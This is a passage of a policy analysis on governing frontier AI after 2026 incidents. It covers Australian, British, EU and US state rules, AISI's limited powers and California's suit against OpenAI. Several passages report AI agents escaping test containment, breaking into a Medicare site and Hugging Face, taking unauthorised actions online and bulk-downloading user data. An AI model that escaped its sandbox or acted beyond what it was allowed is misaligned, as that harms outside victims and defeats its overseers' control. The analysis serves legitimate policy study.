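| When authorities learned | Before OpenAI noticed, according to unnamed sources | Anthropic gives no date; it went public on 30 July and in September | 10 September, 83 days later |

The EU and some US states place duties directly on frontier developers, including reporting certain incidents, but these are not sector rules. A sector's checks start when a supervised organisation builds, buys or uses an AI system, and none of the victims had chosen to use these agents.

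Suppose OpenAI had sold an Australian hospital an appointment-booking assistant in June. The hospital could have tested whether the assistant booked the right patients and kept their records private. The assistant could have passed every test on the day a different OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare site, because the hospital's tests would not have covered that agent.

In April 2026, Australia's prudential regulator said it would act against companies that failed to control AI risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). The regulator had reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds and found that some relied too much on outside AI suppliers. Government policy was to leave AI harms to existing regulators within their own fields, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains.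 An internal experiment at an American AI company did not clearly fall within any of those fields.

Better defences at the target would still have helped. The Medicare site had a flaw, and a stricter security check might have found it before the agent did. Bank supervisors took this approach after Mythos Preview alarmed them in April. But the approach requires each possible victim to prepare for experiments it knows nothing about.

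### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two general laws, neither written for AI. The first covers unfair competition, which includes misleading the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. The second law covers public nuisance, an old category for conditions that endanger a whole community, such as polluted water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Public nuisance law suits frontier risk because the people in danger need not be customers.

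Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The complaint alleges that it could, because the company knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but this conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline.

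Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which gives some support to OpenAI's first point. OpenAI may still have handled a common problem badly, and no court has yet ruled on that.

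The suit also shows how little an outsider can learn without routine access. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a state attorney general got less information through subpoenas than METR got by invitation.

### Whether existing law already covered the break-ins

Three kinds of existing law are relevant to these break-ins, but each has limits that leave a gap. Hacking is a crime, careless companies can be sued, and data-protection law covers stolen personal records. The law firm Sparke Helmore discusses what Australian criminal and privacy law could do about break-ins by AI.

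Computer-crime laws generally punish people who intentionally enter a system without permission. OpenAI says the Medicare breach was unintentional, and an AI agent can't be prosecuted. The Australian government's review of the breach recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence could punish a company for poor precautions even if nobody there intended a break-in.

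Data-protection law fits Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data fairly well, but it fits the Medicare breach badly if the agent took no personal information. Schwab and colleagues found the same problem with older reporting duties, which apply to AI only when their original trigger is present.

Negligence is the strongest part of the objection, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. That works only if somebody discovers the damage and traces it to the company. Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million break-in, and securing it properly would cost $100,000. The expected damage is $200,000, so the precaution is worth buying. But if victims discover the cause and win compensation only a quarter of the time, the company's expected bill is

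$$0.02 \times 0.25 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$50{,}000$$

It would then save money by skipping the precaution, unless it also worried about its reputation. The numbers are invented, but victims don't always discover a breach themselves. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI agents also hijacked a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

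Existing law can also lead to precautions against future incidents. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to secure and monitor its future tests, as a regulator might. Other developers would probably take notice. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and an order would bind only OpenAI.

A requirement to test beforehand would have had to cover the developer's own operations as well as the finished model. For Anthropic's incidents, it might have been enough for a tester to try to reach an outside website from inside the exercise before it started. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI's case was harder because its agents found new flaws in the system meant to contain them. An inspector would have needed skilled hackers to attack that system, and evidence that OpenAI's staff would notice an escape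 and stop the test.

Tests run by a government body can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A rule that required more tests of hacking ability without setting standards for how to run them could therefore cause more break-ins.

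Australia is considering changes that would apply both before and after an incident. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and poorly suited to an incident like this. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027, so for now Australia depends largely on developers to find and report such breaches.

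## Britain's choice to leave AI to existing regulators

Until the Medicare breach, Australia left AI harms to each field's existing regulators. Britain chose the same approach in 2023 and has mostly kept it. It has also built a leading centre for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but AISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

### Shared principles and a promised law

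The Conservative government set out the approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. Existing regulators would apply these in their own fields, using the powers they already had. For instance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would oversee AI in lending, and the medicines regulator would oversee AI in scanners. The government did not plan a general AI law. It expected to eventually give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but first wanted to see how they managed without one.

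Britain's choice mostly left banks under the rules they already had. The financial industry group IRSG describes the main ones in The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026). Firms must design products that give ordinary customers good outcomes, named senior managers must answer for decisions AI makes, and banks must validate their models and keep services running. In January 2026 the approach still had no statutory basis, and financial regulators had written no new AI rules.

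Labour took office in July 2024 and promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, an intention DSIT repeated that November. The requirements would build on voluntary commitments that developers had made at two summits, and sector rules would continue alongside them. But on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

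The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the law look even less likely on 6 December when he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models in a BBC interview, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a British law might cut the country off from new models. The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

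Losing access would do real harm. The ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) reports that staff in two government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments. It is less clear how likely a law would be to cause that loss. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has an AI law. If the British and EU markets were otherwise alike, the EU's stricter rules would account for about four releases in every hundred. But Britain is a much smaller market, so developers have less reason to put up with its rules, and a British law could cause more delay than that comparison suggests.

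Reynolds's argument is weaker if he means that one country can't regulate foreign technology companies at all. Britain had already placed parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft under financial supervision that year.

### The case for existing regulators

The IRSG bases its argument on how AI is used. An AI system that makes lending decisions already falls under lending rules, so a separate AI regulator would ask the bank to prove many of the same things again. Firms pass some of the cost of that duplication on to customers. The group cites the EU's AI Act as a warning, because financial firms found it impractical to run different versions of a system in different countries and in effect applied the EU's rules across the whole business.

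The IRSG also argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, which may be out of date by the time officials finish writing them. General principles last longer, though the IRSG accepts that they leave firms unsure what a regulator expects for a given use. It thinks firms and regulators can work out good practice together. Regulators struggle to hire people who understand AI, so the IRSG suggests secondments and teaching sessions. Those would help a supervisor who has never worked with a language model, but a regulator that learns about AI mainly from the firms it supervises may also adopt their view of the risks.

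The IRSG represents firms that pay for compliance, but much of its argument is sound for banking. Its claim that AI magnifies existing risks and creates no fundamentally new ones is weaker. When the hacking abilities of frontier models alarmed British authorities that spring, the authorities could respond with existing resilience rules, as the IRSG would have wanted, but only because they were worried about attacks on banks, which have a supervisor.

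The IRSG accepts new rules where there is a clearly identified gap, so it disagrees with critics of the British approach partly about how many gaps there are.

### Where no single regulator is in charge

*Regulating AI in the UK*, a July 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, found that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial regulation, so it was unclear who would apply the five principles there. Recruitment and employment were prominent examples, because no regulator monitors them comprehensively, even within regulated industries. The FCA checks how a bank treats borrowers, but the software that sorts the bank's job applications is mostly outside its remit. An uneven network of bodies oversees schools and the police. Government departments that pay benefits or look for tax fraud often have no direct regulator, and neither does much of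 retail.

The institute also commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data-rights agency, which worked through hypothetical cases, including software that manages workers, a lender that uses AI to assess mortgage applicants, and a chatbot that gives benefits advice for the Department for Work and Pensions. AWO found that data-protection and equality law often failed to protect people or give them a workable way to seek redress.

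A rejected mortgage applicant can complain to a free ombudsman. But a worker who gets a bad score from management software first has to find out that the score exists, and may then need to go to an employment tribunal.

Recruitment shows the gap. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a general-purpose model to rank 5,000 applications and interviews the top 200. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask how the company handles personal data, and the equality regulator can act if the ranking puts women or disabled people at a disadvantage. But if the ranking is close to random, it doesn't disadvantage any particular group, and equality law probably does little to address it. No regulator is responsible for checking whether the tool works, as the FDA would for a medical device.

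Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations, although these concerned personal data and fairness more than whether the tools pick good employees. Central government departments now have to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public, so a benefits chatbot should at least appear on a list. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions without human involvement, but people must be able to learn about these decisions and contest them.

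The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the end of November 2026, would strengthen duties on essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The bill does not clearly cover the government's own services. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, ministers promised to review whether the rules should cover those services.

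Most of the ten gaps the Commons committee listed in 2026 concern models. They include the lack of agreed limits on risk, controls on what developers do with models internally before release, compulsory incident reporting, and special safeguards for open-weight models. Giving recruitment a regulator would fix none of these. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention. Reynolds's point about where developers are based is stronger here, because a British duty would be hard to enforce against an experiment inside an American company.

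### What the AI Security Institute can do

AISI, founded in November 2023, is a research organisation within the government's science department. Its more than 100 technical specialists test what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold up, often before release. In October 2026 it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Other countries' institutes also use Inspect, its free software for running such tests.

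AISI therefore has a good chance of finding the hacking abilities that a bank's or hospital's own tests would miss.

Unlike a bank supervisor who wants to see a bank's files, AISI has to negotiate for access. It sees a model only if the developer agrees and, lately, only if the US government doesn't object. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Even a short delay can matter a lot, because a model may launch soon after it is finished. If a developer had planned to give AISI three weeks, a 17-day delay would leave four days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had kept its access by working closely with the developers and the US government.

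| | FCA, looking at a bank | AISI, looking at a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Can demand documents and question staff | Asks the developer |
| Getting a test done | Can make the bank pay for a review by an independent expert | Agrees the test with the developer |
| After a bad result | Can fine the bank or restrict its business | Can warn the developer and ministers |
| What it looks at | The bank's regulated business | The model's abilities in any use |

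AISI can't stop a release. Suppose that a week before launch its testers got a model to take over a practice copy of a hospital network, but the developer thought its safeguards were good enough. AISI could explain why it disagreed, and ministers could pressure the company, but the developer could still launch on schedule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when public and company assessments differ.

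AISI's lack of power has some advantages. Developers may show more to researchers than to an inspector who can fine them, and California's attorney general says even subpoenas got him little from OpenAI. The arrangement has also given Britain early access to models, access that it has no power to demand. It works less well when a developer is in a hurry or has something to hide, which is when testing before release would be most useful.

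A regulator with the power to block releases would also need a standard for using it. In late November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is much harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it can do something dangerous, so a regulator that demanded proof of safety might never approve anything.

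Ministers have considered stronger powers. In September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). That month, members of the House of Lords called for an emergency "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In October the government proposed an AI amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation.

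Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it would go much further and let the government inspect AI companies anywhere, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. If she is right, the government was seeking a power to order some tests only weeks before Reynolds rejected a general testing law. The power would still apply only when an essential service relies on the model, so a model just as good at hacking could go uncovered because no such service used it.

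Burnham hopes to get independent checks on developers through an international agreement instead. He plans to make AI safety a priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. For now, he is offering developers AISI's help with evaluation.

### Growing a market for testers

The government also wants private firms to do more of the testing. In 2024, DSIT counted 524 firms in the British assurance market, which employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Of those firms, 225 also build AI, while 84 specialise in assurance. DSIT had counted only 17 specialists in a 2023 study, which suggests fast growth, although the two studies may have used different search methods.

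Forecasts for the market vary widely. DSIT expected it to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, which works out at

$$\left(\frac{6.53}{1.01}\right)^{1/11} - 1 \approx 18.5\% \text{ a year}$$

By June 2026 the hoped-for figure had risen to nearly £19 billion, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Reaching it would take growth of about 31% a year for 11 years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, but that would take growth of about 64% a year, and they probably have the date wrong. The two larger figures also assume favourable conditions.

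A bigger market would not necessarily mean more testing for frontier risk. Many firms sell advice and training. In DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% knew about risk assessments, but only 35% knew about red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Businesses are unlikely to pay for a test they have never heard of, especially if it mainly benefits strangers whose computers the model might attack.

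The government's 2025 roadmap focused on making the testers more trustworthy, and came with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by the computing body BCS, started work in June 2026. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who do assurance work, describe the skills they need, and identify the information they need from clients. A certification scheme may follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

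These are sensible first steps, because buyers currently can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. The map of information needs addresses the access problem that assurance firms keep raising, but the consortium can't make anyone hand the information over. techUK expects investors, insurers and purchasing departments to supply some of the pressure. By refusing to cover untested systems, an insurer can push companies that want insurance to have theirs tested.

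Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the state to create demand. AISI would help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that meet them. A water company could then choose from a list of certified testers, but the testers would still need the developer's permission to examine the model itself.

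## Laws that apply to frontier developers in the EU and US states

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, while Britain has put one off. These laws apply to a developer because of the model it trains, regardless of how customers use that model. Their requirements differ a lot. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models, while California and New York mostly require them to publish a safety plan and follow it.

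### The EU's two layers

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has one set of duties for uses of AI and another for models. Under the first set, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, document how the system works, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For most listed uses, suppliers assess for themselves whether they meet these requirements. Only some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside body.

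The second layer covers general-purpose models. Any developer that puts one on the EU market has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal presumption is that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for a language model is

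$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion values on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

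If the model behind the four products described earlier went over the threshold, EU law would treat them as follows.

| Route | Duties for the use | Systemic-risk duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's lending agent | High-risk, from December 2027 | Yes |
| Hospital diagnostic product | High-risk if device law requires outside assessment, from August 2028 | Yes |
| Military planning tool | Exempt | Only if the developer also puts the model on the EU's civilian market |
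| Phone app | Mostly disclosure, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI | Yes |

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption refers to systems rather than models, so a developer that also sells the underlying model to civilians still has to test the model. An army could therefore benefit from those tests, even though the Act doesn't require them for the army's own planning tool.

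In the United States, no regulator asks for tests of the phone app's model before or after release. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or recall a model, which neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor any bank supervisor can do. However, a developer doesn't need permission to launch, so the Commission might restrict or recall a model only after millions of people have it.

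### What EU developers have to test

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

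The Act doesn't name the tests or set a pass mark. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and the Commission accepts following it as an adequate way to show compliance. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to satisfy the Commission another way. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, and it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, where the Act says only "without undue delay". For instance, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

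Like the 2011 guidance for American banks, the EU rules for frontier developers set no pass mark, but unlike that guidance, they require developers to look for abilities that nobody plans to use.

The Act is weaker on models that developers keep internal. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face might have been outside these rules, since OpenAI did not intend to release it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use does count if it is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. A hacking test on American servers probably meets neither condition unless something goes wrong. Developers of released models must consider risks from development, but it is unclear how far this duty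 covers experiments with a different model.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the omnibus. The regulation delayed the duties that apply to uses of AI but did not change those that apply to models.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
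| Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the model duties.

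The delay reverses the usual order for 16 months, during which the Commission can fine a developer for failing to test whether its model helps hackers, but the Act's rules for lending and hiring software don't yet apply. The gap matters less in lending, where banks are still supervised and subject to older laws, than in hiring, where often nobody checks whether the software works. The EU waited because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. That is a fair reason, because a company can't show that it meets an unfinished standard.

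The delay also leaves a loophole for products that reach the market before the deadline. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements, although few could leave a tool built on a language model unchanged for long. For systems that public authorities use, the final deadline is August 2030.

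The amended Act's two provisions on access to the underlying model also start in December 2027 at the earliest, because they belong to the high-risk rules. Under the first, a developer whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The second mentions access for "testing and validation", but it doesn't apply if the developer clearly states that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers can be fined for breaking either provision. These rules could ease the lack of access that banks, device makers and assurance firms face.

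The omnibus also moved some duties back to sector law. Machinery now comes under the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission can drop particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which duties. The new definition of "safety component" is narrower, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone.

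These changes reduce protection against frontier risk only slightly, because the duties they affect concern whether a product performs its intended function safely. A lift with an AI controller needs to be tested as a lift, and existing lift inspectors are probably the best people to do that.

The omnibus made the AI Office the only enforcer for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure and most systems from financial institutions, which stay with national authorities. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff, order access to the system and bring in outside experts. These are many of the powers a bank examiner has, but the Act gives the office few duties to enforce for an ordinary chatbot. The omnibus says the office should get adequate resources,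 but doesn't set a staffing level.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, when a new ability would require stronger safeguards, how they protect their models from theft, and whether they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

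SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and has opened registration for large developers before it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that will oversee these developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. New York has in effect extended a sector regulator's authority to frontier developers, whether or not a bank uses their models.

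Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Commission can evaluate the model; outside evaluators under the voluntary code | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
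| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | None required; the developer says whether it used any | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

Only the EU requires developers to run tests. In California and New York, a developer chooses its own tests and breaks the law if it doesn't follow its plan. Suppose one developer promises to hire outside hackers to test every model, then skips a test to meet a launch date. Another promises only an internal review and carries it out. Only the first has broken the law, though it may know much more about its models. Developers therefore have some reason to promise less. An Illinois audit would have the same weakness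 if auditors only compared a company's conduct with its own plan.

Published plans still let researchers and journalists compare what companies promise, let customers ask about missing tests, and give state attorneys general written commitments to enforce. The EU gets more detailed evidence from developers but keeps most of it confidential, so a hospital choosing between two models learns little from it.

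California also covers models that stay inside the company better than the EU does. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The state sees only what the developer decided to assess, but the duty applies even if the model hasn't been released and no accident has occurred.

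Reporting deadlines and fines vary widely. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in immediate danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum for model developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion. A company of that size earns $1 million in less than half an hour, so a state fine by itself is unlikely to change a launch decision, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

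A short deadline also helps only if the law covers the incident. California's SB 53 covers injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it, which is longer than any of these deadlines. But nobody was hurt, and the breach probably didn't meet any part of SB 53's definition. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two general laws rather than SB 53, which had been in force for months. He may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to SB 53's definition, such as the stronger court orders they allow.

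### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 shares some elements with the state laws but has no penalties. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Its measures include protections against models unintentionally getting into systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

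Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents. The accord's outside auditors could still be useful, because if six large companies hire auditors, those auditors will gain experience that Illinois needs by 2028. The accord also leaves open that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", so companies that signed it would find it harder to argue later that an audit is impractical.

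The federal government can also restrict a model directly. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available, according to Fortune (2026). None of the three state laws provides for a step this strong. In August, however, the White House declined to publish the voluntary framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with developers, and companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It makes sense to keep individual test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass them, but there is less reason to withhold who has to be tested and what happens after a bad result.

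### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. A court has to strike the law down, or Congress has to override it with a federal law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then to override state AI laws and argues that neither a president nor an agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's AI law has already been challenged in court, but it concerns uses such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it wouldn't necessarily decide what happens to SB 53.

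The most detailed proposal in Congress came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

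The trade might not have been bad for managing frontier risk. Two federal audits a year are more than Illinois requires, and California and New York don't require any. The value of the audits would have depended largely on what the auditors had to test and what happened if a company failed. The freeze would also have stopped states from responding to a new danger for three years, a long time when models improve this quickly.

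By late 2026 no federal law had replaced the state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in force after the November midterm elections, though she thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Whether to regulate uses or models

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang et al., first appeared June 2025) argues that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation because their uses share no single objective. This objection applies to all these laws.

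Older AI systems mostly helped someone make a decision. Software that screens tenants, job applicants or borrowers raises much the same concerns about whether the decision is fair, whether the person affected knows about it, and whether anyone can explain it. One set of rules can therefore cover all three uses. A general-purpose model has too many unrelated uses for that, so legislators have to base rules on technical features such as the computing power used in training.

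Computing power is easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues think a threshold based on it will catch the wrong systems. It may include a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computation and miss a bot that spreads false news but needs little. Developers may also redesign their products to stay outside the rule, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage. The paper's example is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be at least as risky.

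The argument holds for harms like unfair lending, which depend on how a bank sets up its agent. But some risks give all uses a common objective. A bank, a hospital, an army and a phone app user have different purposes, but none of them should have a model that breaks into strangers' computers on its own initiative. A criminal can also misuse the phone app, whatever purpose its developer states. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk reflects this, because it refers to the model's abilities and to harm that can spread through everything built on it.

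Wang and colleagues accept part of this answer. They allow rules for the technology itself as a last resort, but only if rules about its uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and caused by the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their examples of harms that could justify such rules include AI-made biological weapons and loss of control over advanced AI.

Hacking seems to meet the first two conditions. The 2026 break-ins fell outside every sector's rules and showed a real danger, though most of the known damage was limited. The third condition is harder to judge because nobody has good figures for the costs. The costs are probably modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model, since these laws cover few companies and most of them already test for hacking. They would rise quickly if legislators applied the same duties to thousands of small firms that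 adapt a model for their customers.

The paper is right that thresholds go out of date. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, then after two years a model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

A smaller model could fall well below the EU's threshold and be just as good at hacking as a larger one. But the threshold only determines which developers have to test their models, and the tests measure hacking ability directly. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the Commission's power to designate smaller models matters. Revenue limits like those in California and New York have a similar problem, because a small company can release a model that is dangerous no matter who uses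 it.

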